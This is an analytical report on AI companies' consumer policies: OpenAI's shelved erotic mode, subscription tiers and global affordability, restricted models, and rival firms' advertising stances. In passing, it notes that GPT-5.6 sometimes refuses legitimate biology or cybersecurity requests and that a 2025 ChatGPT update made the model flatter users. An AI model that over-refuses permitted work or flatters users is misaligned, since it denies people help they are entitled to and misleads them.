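### The erotic mode that OpenAI shelved

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, on the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, he had not told his staff beforehand. After the announcement, OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' wellbeing.

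The council's eight members unanimously warned that people could become unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT with adult mode and that minors would find ways to access it. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI nevertheless continued to work on the feature. At one point, the company's age-prediction software mistook about 12% of minors for adults. The Decoder reports that about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so at that error rate roughly 12 million of them could have got access.

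In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who had objected to the feature. According to Landymore, the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague and said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false". The public evidence does not show which account is right.

OpenAI delayed the launch twice and shelved the feature in March 2026, saying it first wanted to research the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. Its advisers had asked for something close to that, but by then OpenAI also faced other pressures. The Next Web reports that engineers struggled to keep illegal scenarios out of the model's output, and that some investors saw "relatively small upside" for the risk to OpenAI's reputation. TechSpot notes that those investors had recently watched xAI face bans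 and legal threats over sexualised images made with its chatbot Grok.

The decision is some evidence that OpenAI will give up a feature likely to increase users' attachment. It is weaker evidence that warnings about their welfare are enough, since the company kept going after its advisers objected and stopped once the feature also looked like a poor investment. In September 2026 the mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

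### Safeguards since 2025

OpenAI has made several changes that should reduce dependence. Since August 2025 ChatGPT has suggested a break during long sessions, though users can dismiss the message with a click. That month the company said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness, which would address ratings that arrive too early. In October it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. Its ad policy now bars ads from conversations that show unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. Some American states have also passed laws on companion chatbots.

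Outside researchers found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. Nina Vasan's laboratory at Stanford University worked with the child-safety group Common Sense Media to compare the two models. Vasan, a psychiatrist, told the *New York Times* that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found a marked improvement, except in how the model responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

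OpenAI has also given users more control over the chatbot's manner, including the option of a "friendly" personality for those who found GPT-5 cold. This respects the wishes of adults who enjoy a warm chatbot and know what it is, but it also lets people prone to dependence choose the version most likely to encourage it.

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a more restricted service, and began enrolling every user it identified as under 18 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). The chatbot is supposed to avoid romantic language and never imply that it has feelings. Parents can block access at set times and receive alerts about certain serious risks.

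Elgan (2026) argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that the launch was an admission that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful but chooses not to do so for adults because the harms are profitable. Elgan is largely right that this is a choice, since a company that can stop a chatbot from implying to a 17-year-old that it has feelings can do the same for a 40-year-old. But profit is only one possible reason for that choice. When OpenAI staff argued over Replika in 2020, some held that adults should be free to form attachments to chatbots.

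The restrictions may not work reliably even for teenagers. In October 2026 Common Sense Media called the teen version an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that some of the guardrails did not work as OpenAI had described them. Teenagers whom the age-prediction software mistakes for adults do not get those guardrails at all.

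## Who is left out when better AI costs money?

Zoë Hitzig's second fear was that if companies charged for AI instead of selling ads, the best of it would go to people who can pay. At the end of 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini all have free plans, so price alone stops few people with an internet connection from using a chatbot. Price has much more effect on which model they get and how much work it will do for them. Companies also cap what free users can do and reserve some models for approved organisations, no matter how much anyone else would pay.

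### What each plan includes

All three companies sell models of several sizes. OpenAI's, from smallest to largest, are Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra. Anthropic's are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable, and Google's Gemini 4 comes as Hydrogen, Neon and Carbon. The more expensive plans also allow more use of agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing a program, with little supervision.

The table gives American prices before tax. Most of it comes from the companies' own pages from late November and early December 2026, mainly OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's plan comparison and Google's *Get more out of Gemini*.

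| Plan | Monthly price | Strongest model | Amount of use | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | $0 | Luna in chat | Unlimited text; limits on files, images and other tools | Codex, for programming |
| ChatGPT Go | $8 | Luna in chat | Unlimited text; higher limits on tools | Codex |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | Sol in chat, Astra for agents | Limits on longer thinking | Codex, and Work for research and documents |
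| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | Astra | Larger allowances | The same, plus always-on "dots" |
| Claude Free | $0 | Sonnet | Limited | No Claude Code or scheduled tasks |
| Claude Pro | $20 | Opus; Fable costs extra | More than Free | Claude Code and scheduled tasks |
| Claude Max | $100 | Fable, for up to half the weekly allowance | 5 times Pro | As Pro |
| Claude Ultra | $200 | As Max | 10 times Pro each week | As Pro |
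| Gemini, free | $0 | Google chooses automatically | Limited | Antigravity, for programming, with basic limits |
| Google AI Plus | $4.99 | Hydrogen | 2 times the free plan | Adds a browsing agent, in the US and India |
| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | Neon | 4 times the free plan | Higher limits |
| Google AI Ultra | $99.99 or $199.99 | Carbon | 20 or 80 times the free plan | Highest limits |

OpenAI's documents are inconsistent about which version of Luna free users have. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list GPT-6 Luna for them from October, but its help pages still listed the older GPT-5.6 Luna in December. Either way, someone who pays $8 for Go gets the same chat model as a free user and may also see ads.

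If about one in 18 ChatGPT users still subscribes, roughly nine in ten have nothing better than Luna for conversation, even allowing for those whose employers pay.

Buyers can't easily tell how much work a plan will do. An agent allowance "does not correspond to a fixed number of messages or tasks", according to OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex*, because hard tasks use more of it than easy ones. Buyers can still compare prices using the advertised multiples of usage. Google charges about $5 for each free plan's worth of use on its Pro plan, but half that on its $199.99 plan. Claude has no such bulk discount. Max offers five times Pro's usage for five times the price, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, and Ultra offers ten times the weekly allowance for $200, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026).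 Only Claude subscriptions above $20 cover Fable, Anthropic's best public model.

### The same price in three countries

A $20-a-month plan costs $240 a year, and a $200-a-month plan costs $2,400. National income per person is roughly $84,000 in the United States, $10,000 in Brazil and $1,000 in Uganda, close to the World Bank's figures for 2024.

| Share of average annual income | $20 plan | $200 plan |
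|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| Brazil | 2.4% | 24% |
| Uganda | 24% | 240% |

An average Ugandan would therefore spend as large a share of income on ChatGPT Plus as an average Brazilian would on the $200 plan. This comparison is crude because the averages include children, and the people most likely to want a subscription, such as programmers and students at good universities, are often better off than their neighbours. But most people in each country earn less than the average.

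Companies also charge less in some places. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* says the price of Go is adjusted in certain markets, and Anthropic's *What is the Pro plan?* says the price of Claude Pro varies by region. However, Anthropic has no standing discount for individuals, whatever their income. Paying can also be awkward. OpenAI bills in US dollars in most countries, according to its *What is ChatGPT Go?*, and it began accepting MoMo, a mobile wallet common in Vietnam, only in October 2026.

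### From fewer messages to a smaller model

Until August 2026, OpenAI limited free users mainly by quantity. Its *Pricing* page from June listed limited messages and a maximum of about 12 pages of text per request, but free and paid plans had the same everyday model, GPT-5.5 Instant. In August, OpenAI removed the limit on text chats and moved Free and Go users to the Luna model, while Plus and Pro subscribers got Sol. OpenAI presented this as wider access, writing that "access shapes opportunity", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers*. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* described the change as giving free users more chats but a weaker model.

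Luna, the model for free users, was weaker than the subscribers' model, Sol, but more accurate than GPT-5.5 Instant, which it replaced. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests on financial, medical and legal questions, answers containing at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol. If 100 out of 1,000 answers from GPT-5.5 Instant contained an error, 38 of Luna's and 32 of Sol's would. Free users would then get about a fifth more faulty answers than subscribers, but far fewer than either group got before.

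OpenAI ran this test itself, and it measured one kind of mistake. It didn't measure performance on long or difficult work, where a larger model and more thinking time should help most. Free users can press a "Think" button for harder questions, but Luna answers those too. But the free plan now seems nearly as good as the paid one for someone who wants to know whether two medicines are safe together, which is a success for broad benefit.

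Menu pricing would predict this change, and other parts of ChatGPT show the same pattern. In September, Go subscribers lost the full voice model and got up to three hours a day with a smaller one, according to the Hungarian edition of OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések* (2026). Plus subscribers kept the full model for three hours a day, and those on the $200 plan had no limit.

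The remaining caps matter most to people who need help with documents. A woman trying to understand her father's hospital records can ask as many questions as she likes, but she may run out of file uploads, or fill up the conversation and have to start again. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* warns that the summary carried into a new chat may omit an earlier instruction. She can work around these limits by pasting in one passage at a time, but only if she knows which passages matter.

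### Does a better model help its users more?

Unequal access to better models matters more the more those models help the people using them. The most direct evidence that they help comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), in which the economist Ali Merali gave professional translators one of 13 models or no model, and paid them more for better work. With each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model, translators finished 12.3% faster, earned 16.1% more per minute and produced work that graders rated 0.18 standard deviations higher, a modest improvement.

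In the experiment, better models increased the speed of less skilled translators about four times as much as that of more skilled ones. If that held for other work, a pay barrier would most harm people with the least expertise, who are also less likely to be able to afford the subscription. But the experiment covered only one occupation, and every model in it was weaker than the ones companies now give away. Making a poor translation decent may be worth more than improving one that is already good.

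The comparison is different for agents, because the free alternative is often doing the job yourself. If a chatbot explains how to reorganise a small shop's accounts, the owner still has to spend the weekend doing it, whereas an agent with access to the files can do most of the work while she serves customers. That is a bigger difference than six fewer mistakes in a thousand answers, though how much it is worth depends on how often the agent gets the work right.

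### Models outside every plan

No plan in Anthropic's public comparison, including those for large companies, offers its Mythos models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, mostly ones that build or maintain important software. Anthropic said it did this because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that a general release would help attackers before defenders had repaired their systems.

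OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, in a similar way. In October it invited laboratories at American universities to apply for up to 30 free ChatGPT Business seats for up to 12 months, but they need separate "trusted-access" approval to use GPT-Rosalind. A laboratory in Nairobi can't apply for the free seats. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI sells widely, may also refuse higher-risk requests about biology or cybersecurity, and OpenAI acknowledges that this sometimes blocks legitimate ones.

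The safety reason is credible. A tool that finds flaws in a bank's software is as useful to a thief as to the bank, and a company cannot take back what a thief has learnt. Selective release can also produce widely shared gains. If an approved company uses such a model to fix flaws in a web browser, everyone who uses the browser is safer, including people who have never paid for AI.

Limiting access for safety can also suit a company commercially, however. Computing power is scarce, and a company that is short of it has a reason to keep its most demanding models for a few customers. The shortage has already affected Fable, which has no comparable safety restriction. Anthropic at first planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and sell it only by usage because it was concerned about computing capacity, according to *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026). There is no comparable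 evidence that capacity explains the limits on Mythos. If safety is the main reason for them, Anthropic should admit small defenders, such as a volunteer who maintains widely used software, as readily as large customers, and should widen access as its safeguards improve.

### The case that the gap is closing

The strongest reply to Hitzig's fear is that AI services that people pay for in one year tend to be free the next. In January 2026 an $8 Go subscription bought unlimited chats with GPT-5.2 Instant. Seven months later free users had unlimited chats with a newer and more accurate model. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price developers paid for a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a standard test of knowledge fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

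Cheap plans are also getting cheaper. The Decoder's *Google overhauls its AI subscriptions at I/O 2026* (2026) listed Google AI Plus at $7.99 in May; by November it was $4.99, with twice the storage. Google has offered college students a free year of its Pro plan. In India, OpenAI began giving away a year of Go in November 2025, and Google gave many customers of the mobile network Jio 18 months of its Pro plan. What happens after these free promotions end will be better evidence of lasting access than the offers themselves, and the first of OpenAI's free years should have run out in November 2026.

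Competition limits how far a company can reserve its best model for the rich. Willison thinks that pressure from GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps from Kimi 3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, forced Anthropic to keep Fable in its subscriptions in July. Anthropic kept it only in plans costing $100 a month or more. Subscribers to the $20 plan got a one-time credit of $100 and then had to pay by usage, and The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* judged that they had effectively lost access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, the terms for Fable 5.2 late in the year were the same, apart from some extra usage at its launch.

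Open-weight models also limit prices. The best of them are some months behind the best closed models, so if a company charges too much for last year's abilities, others will sell them for less. Few individuals can run the largest open-weight models, which need several expensive chips. People in poor countries benefit mainly when another company hosts such a model cheaply, or when a smaller version that runs on an ordinary laptop is good enough.

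All this is persuasive about what people could use, but actual use is still very unequal. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in poorer ones. Six months earlier the figures were 22.9% and 13.1%. Microsoft stressed that the gap had widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, but the richer group's rate stayed at about 1.75 times the poorer group's.

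Claude's users are more concentrated in richer countries. In September 2025 the *Anthropic Economic Index* compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of population, India's about a quarter and Nigeria's a fifth. Claude has no cheap plan and is popular with programmers, so these figures probably exaggerate the inequality for chatbots in general. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, found that ChatGPT was growing faster in lower-income countries.

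Price can't be the main cause of these differences, because the basic service was free in all of these countries. The same is true within the United States. In a Pew Research Center survey in early 2025, about half of college graduates had used ChatGPT, compared with 18% of adults with no more than a high-school education, though both groups could use it for free. Making Plus free would not remove the other causes. People whose work is mostly writing and analysis have more reason to try a chatbot, and in poor countries many people have no reliable connection or find that the models work badly in their language.

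### The gap moves to agents

AI companies are much less likely to offer free, unlimited agents than free, unlimited chat. Chat is becoming cheap enough to give away partly because a person can read only so many answers in a day. An agent can work all night, and one person can run several at once, so the cost of serving a heavy user has no such natural limit.

In 2026 OpenAI extended some features to free users and added others for customers on its expensive plans. The visual, interactive answers that came with GPT-6 in October began reaching free users a day after they reached paying customers. A feature that analyses people's bank accounts spread to free users in the United States the same month. The top price for a ChatGPT plan rose from $200 to $500, with faster versions of the top models, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. Dots started at $100 a month for individuals. At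 the end of October OpenAI doubled the agent allowance for Pro subscribers at $100 and $500, and for those at $200 who had a lower allowance, but left the Plus allowance unchanged.

Anthropic also considered limiting Claude Code, its programming agent, to plans costing $100 a month or more. Its pricing page showed this restriction for part of a day in April before the company reversed it, as Willison reported in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* (2026). Claude Code is still on the $20 plan, but free users don't have it.

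Free users do get some agents. According to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*, Codex is available on every ChatGPT plan, but Free and Go don't include its cloud version, which keeps working while the user's computer is asleep. In Codex, free users get Terra, a better model than they have for conversation. TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* (2026) also listed limited use of Work on the free plan, although OpenAI's own list of models for Work starts at Plus. These allowances let people learn what an agent can do and could be enough for a student to finish a small project, but someone who depends on an agent every day would soon need to pay.

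So the gap in answers has narrowed a great deal, but a gap has opened in delegated work. This new gap may also close as prices fall, and dots have existed for only a few months. But companies keep releasing new, more expensive agents, and in some kinds of work being a year behind is a serious disadvantage.

A $100-a-month agent plan might save a web developer ten hours of work a month. For a developer in Kansas City who earns $50 an hour, those hours are worth $500, so she would gain $400 by subscribing. For one in Kampala who earns $5 an hour, they are worth $50, so she would lose $50, even if she had the money to subscribe. If the two bid for the same jobs online, the Kansas City developer could then take on more of them. At a local price of $30, the Kampala developer would subscribe too. OpenAI already adjusts the price of its Go plan in some markets, but Go is built around cheap text.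 Ten hours of an agent's computing costs the company about the same wherever the customer lives.

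## How do other companies justify carrying or refusing ads?

OpenAI defends its ads as a way to serve people who cannot pay. Its rivals face similar serving costs and have chosen different policies. They usually justify these as good for users, but most of the policies also suit the company's existing business.

| Company | Policy on ads and its chatbot | Main sources of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pledged in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads | Business customers, subscriptions |
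| Google | Ads in AI Mode; none yet in the Gemini app, but hiring to build them | Ads, cloud computing |
| Meta | Uses chats with Meta AI to choose ads on its other services | Ads |
| Microsoft | Ads in Copilot | Business software, cloud computing |
| Amazon | Ads in its shopping assistant, Rufus | Shopping, cloud computing |
| xAI | Announced in 2025 that Grok would carry ads | Ads on the social network X, subscriptions |
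| Perplexity | Introduced ads in 2024, then dropped them | Subscriptions |

### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* promises that users will not see sponsored links beside their conversations and that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers. OpenAI also promises that advertisers will not influence ChatGPT's answers, but it does not promise to keep sponsored links away from conversations.

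Anthropic argues that people expect a mix of paid and unpaid results from a search engine, but reveal more to an assistant. By its own analysis, an appreciable share of conversations with Claude concern sensitive or deeply personal matters. It gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads can look for the cause, while the owner of an ad-supported one also gains if the conversation leads to a purchase.

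Labelled ads below the answer, like OpenAI's, would avoid much of that problem. Anthropic objects to them too, because they would give it an incentive to get people to use Claude for longer and more often, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also argues that an advertising goal could have unpredictable results, because researchers are still learning how the goals set for models shape their behaviour. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users gives that argument some support. Anthropic also shares Zoë Hitzig's view that ad businesses tend to expand and blur boundaries that were once clear.

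Anthropic's pledge is not permanent. If the company needs to "revisit this approach", it promises only to be transparent about its reasons. The pledge may also leave room for commissions. Anthropic wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings, provided that the user starts them and not an advertiser. But even when a user asks Claude to book a flight, a commission from one airline could affect which flight Claude recommends. Anthropic says it would like helpfulness to remain Claude's only incentive, which suggests it would refuse such payments, but the pledge doesn't explicitly rule them out.

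### The Super Bowl argument

Anthropic promoted its policy with four commercials, two of them meant for the Super Bowl. The tagline was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* lists the commercials' titles as "Betrayal", "Deception", "Treachery" and "Violation". In one, a man asks how to communicate better with his mother, and a therapist representing the chatbot interrupts her advice to promote a dating site for meeting older women.

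Sam Altman called Anthropic's commercials funny but "clearly dishonest", and wrote that OpenAI "would obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them", according to Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'*. He was right about the ads OpenAI had announced, because the commercials show active steering, whereas OpenAI had promised labelled ads below the answers and has so far kept to that. Many viewers would have thought the commercials showed ads that were about to arrive, though Anthropic could defend them as a forecast of where ad revenue leads. Anthropic's written case against labelled ads is fairer and more interesting.

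The commercials also make steering look easy to spot, because the dating site promotion is obvious. In the e-book experiments, most people missed the chatbot's unlabelled promotion.

Altman countered that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", while OpenAI wants to reach billions who cannot pay for subscriptions. He added that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the whole United States. That is plausible given ChatGPT's size, but he gave no figures.

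Taken literally, the charge is wrong, because Claude has a free plan without ads. That plan offers a larger model than ChatGPT's free plan but has tighter usage limits. Claude might be better for someone with a few hard questions a week, but ChatGPT would be better for someone who asks questions all day.

But Altman has a point about breadth. In its pledge, Anthropic said it might consider cheaper plans and regional prices, but by December it had no equivalent of OpenAI's Go plan. Anthropic also said it was investing in smaller models so that its free service "remains at the frontier of intelligence". That overstates what the free service offers, since it excludes Anthropic's two largest public models.

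Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026) reports that Altman also called Anthropic "authoritarian", and that OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, wrote "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control." Both complaints are about how Anthropic restricts the use of its models and don't address its argument about advertising.

### Google's "no plans"

Google has never objected in principle to ads in AI products. It shows them in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, but kept them out of the separate Gemini app. According to ExchangeWire's *Digest* (2025), the trade magazine Adweek reported in December 2025 that Google had been briefing advertisers about Gemini ads for 2026, and Google denied it. Dan Taylor, Google's vice president of global ads, wrote that there were no ads in the app and no current plans for any.

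Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, repeated this in January 2026. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026), he said there was "nothing wrong with ads", which had paid for much of the consumer internet. But an assistant is supposed to work for the individual, and he thought nobody had fully worked out how ads fit with that. He considered search different because people who search show clear intent.

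By April Google sounded more ready to put ads in Gemini. Asked about them on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said ad formats that worked in AI Mode would transfer successfully to the Gemini app, though "we're not rushing anything here".

In late November, Google DeepMind advertised for an engineering director to build ads into the Gemini app. The listing, which the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found, describes models that would combine clues from several messages to tell when someone might want to buy something, then match that person with advertisers' offers. It also requires paid content to be safe and clearly distinguishable. After the Bureau contacted Google, the company changed "GeminiApp Ads" in the job title to "GeminiApp Monetization" but left the description alone, and it declined to comment (Horne, 2026, *Google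 Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*).

So Hassabis's January statement no longer holds in any ordinary sense. Google has announced no launch and could still change its mind, but a company hiring someone to build a product has plans for it. The job listing doesn't prove that he was wrong in January, since plans can change in ten months, but it makes Adweek's report more believable.

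His distinction between search and assistants has also weakened, because search is becoming more like an assistant. Schindler told investors that Gemini's understanding of intent lets Google show ads on long, complex searches that used to be hard to earn money from. In October 2026 Google updated its privacy policy to let insights from Gmail, Photos and Drive shape ads in AI Mode, as Osmundson (2026) reported in *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*. This applies only to people who connect those services, according to Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search* (2026). But someone who connects their email so that AI Mode can find a hotel booking may not be thinking about ads.

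Alphabet's revenue from search and related products rose 12% to $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its total of $127.58 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). These figures don't support Dergarabedian's argument, in *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (2026), that a loss of income from traditional search forced Google towards Gemini ads.

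A more likely explanation is that Google could afford to wait. If ads in the Gemini app earned roughly what ChatGPT's earn now, $2.50 a year from each monthly user, Google would make $2.5 billion a year from the app's billion users. That is about 0.5% of Alphabet's revenue at its latest quarterly pace, a far smaller share than ads already contribute at OpenAI. Waiting also let OpenAI take the risk of annoying users first, and Hassabis said his team would watch how those users reacted. Over a longer period, though, Google loses a chance to sell an ad each time a shopping question moves from Search to an app without ads.

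Google's search profits have not made the free version of Gemini especially generous either. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that from 9 October free accounts could use only Flash-Lite, one of the three models they had before, and that Google gave no reason for the change.

### Meta's ads outside the chat

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to help choose the posts and ads they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. When it announced the policy that October, it gave the example of a user who chats about hiking and later sees ads for hiking boots. Meta justified the policy as a way to make posts and ads more relevant. It already used likes and follows for this purpose, and it presented conversations as one more signal of people's interests.

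Ads brought in about 98% of Meta's revenue in 2024, so it can profit from a free chatbot without showing ads in it. At launch, its policy of using chats with Meta AI to personalise ads did not apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Elsewhere, people could adjust their ad preferences, but they could keep their chats from being used this way only by not using Meta AI.

Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to choose ads. This kind of rule is in one respect better than OpenAI's rules about which conversations can carry ads, because it limits which conversations the ad system can use, wherever the ad later appears. But loneliness and worry about money are not on Meta's list. And because the ad appears in another app, perhaps days later, a user is unlikely to connect it with something she told a chatbot.

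### Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Perplexity

Microsoft put ads in its chatbot well before OpenAI did. It places them below Copilot's answers and argues that conversations make ads more relevant. In 2024 it introduced short explanations of how an ad relates to the conversation. These explanations tell users why they are seeing the ad, but they also bring the chatbot closer to promoting the product. Search and news advertising was about 5% of Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year, so the company has less need than Meta to push chatbot ads further.

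Amazon shows ads in Rufus, the assistant in its shopping app. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in 2025 that ads could eventually help people discover products through its Alexa+ assistant. People who use Rufus are already shopping and probably expect it to sell them something. Alexa+ also helps run people's homes and answers general questions, so more of Anthropic's objections to ads would apply there.

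Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions, which would help xAI cover the cost of chips. He argued that the ideal time to advertise a solution is when someone is trying to solve a problem. Of these companies' plans, this sounds closest to active steering, though a clearly labelled suggestion could still be a sponsored placement.

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, began selling sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024, saying that subscriptions alone would not bring in enough to share revenue with publishers. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that it had phased the ads out because executives feared they would make users doubt its answers. That is a good reason, but the ads had also earned very little. And in April 2025 its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, had said that one purpose of its new web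 browser was to learn more about users to target ads better. The company seems to have become more concerned about trust as its advertising prospects worsened.

### Principle or revenue?

Existing revenue explains most of these policies. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all had ad businesses, and all have put ads in an AI product, used chats to target ads or announced that they would. Anthropic, which said in 2025 that businesses brought in about 80% of its revenue, refuses ads. OpenAI had no ad business but had hundreds of millions of free users to pay for. But with so few companies, it's easy to find a pattern after the fact. The cause may also run the other way, since founders who distrust advertising may choose to sell to businesses.

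Refusing ads has probably cost Anthropic little. If Claude had 100 million free users (an invented figure) and earned $2.50 a year from ads for each, that would bring in $250 million, less than 2% of the $16.3 billion of revenue in Anthropic's stock market filing. The pledge also helps to sell Claude. Scott Galloway, a marketing professor, called it classic brand strategy in Fortune (2026), because OpenAI was counting on ads to meet its growth projections and could not easily match it. A company that cared only about profit might well have made the same pledge, though that doesn't make Anthropic's insincere.

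Anthropic's reason for refusing ads would be clearer if principle and revenue conflicted. Suppose its sales to businesses stalled while free use of Claude tripled. If Anthropic then introduced ads, revenue would look like the better explanation of its earlier refusal. Continuing to refuse ads while keeping the free plan about as good as before, at real cost to the company, would be strong evidence of principle. Refusing ads but cutting back the free plan would be much weaker evidence, because the loss would fall on people who cannot pay.

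Hassabis's stated worry was about trust and whom an assistant works for. If Google publishes evidence on those questions before it launches ads in Gemini, and holds back if the evidence is bad, his caution will look genuine. If Google launches the ads without that evidence once AI Mode has shown that the formats make money, it will look more like the company was waiting for proof of revenue.

A company without ads can still profit from what people tell its chatbot. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users on its consumer plans to let it train models on their chats, and said it would keep their data for up to five years if they agreed. Users can refuse, and Anthropic does not use the chats to sell ads, but the chats have commercial value if they help it build a better model.

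Heavy use can also be profitable when customers pay by usage. If a model writes 300 lines of code where 100 would do, the customer pays more. Software companies can limit this by comparing bills and switching providers. But someone who gives an agent an open-ended job, such as finding the cheapest way to move house, can't easily tell whether it needed 40 steps or 20.

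## What holds a company to its mission and its promises?

Anthropic can drop its pledge on ads as long as it explains why, and OpenAI can rewrite its advertising principles. Users therefore depend on others, such as directors, judges and regulators, to make the companies keep their promises. Facebook and Google made comparable commitments early on, and their records give some idea of how long such commitments last.

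### Facebook's votes

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of use, and many users thought it was claiming permanent rights over everything they had posted. After protests, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave users a vote on future policy changes. The votes would be binding only if at least 30% of active users took part, and turnout never came close. In June 2012 about 343,000 people voted and 87% of them opposed a new policy, which Facebook adopted anyway. That December it held a vote on whether to end the voting system. About 669,000 people took part and 88% wanted to keep it, but Facebook had a billion users by then, so a binding result needed some 300 million votes. Facebook's rule allowed it to disregard both results, and it abolished the system.

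Facebook's record on privacy was worse. In November 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, charged the company with deceiving its users. According to the complaint, Facebook had made friend lists public in December 2009, even for people who had chosen to hide them, and had given advertisers information it had promised not to share. Facebook settled without admitting the charges and accepted outside privacy audits for 20 years. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of breaking that settlement. The penalty came nearly ten years after the friend lists became public and equalled about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue.

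The votes are a useful comparison because Facebook's promise included a way out, as do Anthropic's pledge and OpenAI's test-only rule on sensitive topics. A company can follow the exact terms of such promises and still do what its critics feared.

The comparison with Facebook is weaker on competition. Someone who left Facebook lost touch with friends who stayed, whereas a ChatGPT user can switch to Claude or Gemini without persuading anyone else to move, though switching becomes harder once a chatbot has years of their history. But people tell chatbots things they would never post on Facebook, so a similar breach could do more harm.

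### Google's mixed motives

In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then Stanford students, published a paper describing their new search engine, Google. In an appendix they predicted that search engines funded by ads would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". The top result in their prototype for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers, and they doubted that a search engine paid by phone companies could have justified that result to them. They worried even more about search engines selling places in the results, because users could not tell which companies had paid. Google launched its own self-service ad system in 2000.

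Their prediction was about half right. Google has kept ads separate from its ordinary search results, and there is no good public evidence that advertisers can buy a place in those results. But in 2012 it began charging shops to appear in its product search, which had been free. In 2013 FTC staff wrote to search companies that their ads had become harder to tell apart from other results. In August 2024 a federal judge, ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, cited a 2020 internal study in which Google concluded that it would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse.

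So a rule like answer independence can survive for decades while the ads around the answers multiply and their labels become less noticeable. That is mildly encouraging for ChatGPT, but Google had more people watching it. Website owners, whose income depends on their ranking, check its ordinary results every day, and a paid ranking would be hard to hide from all of them. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, and nobody has the same reason to monitor its wording. Google also shows a list of links, so a user who distrusts the first can try the second.

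Google included its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, but as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out, the motto was not legally binding. OpenAI and Anthropic have both chosen a legal form meant to give a company's purpose more force.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

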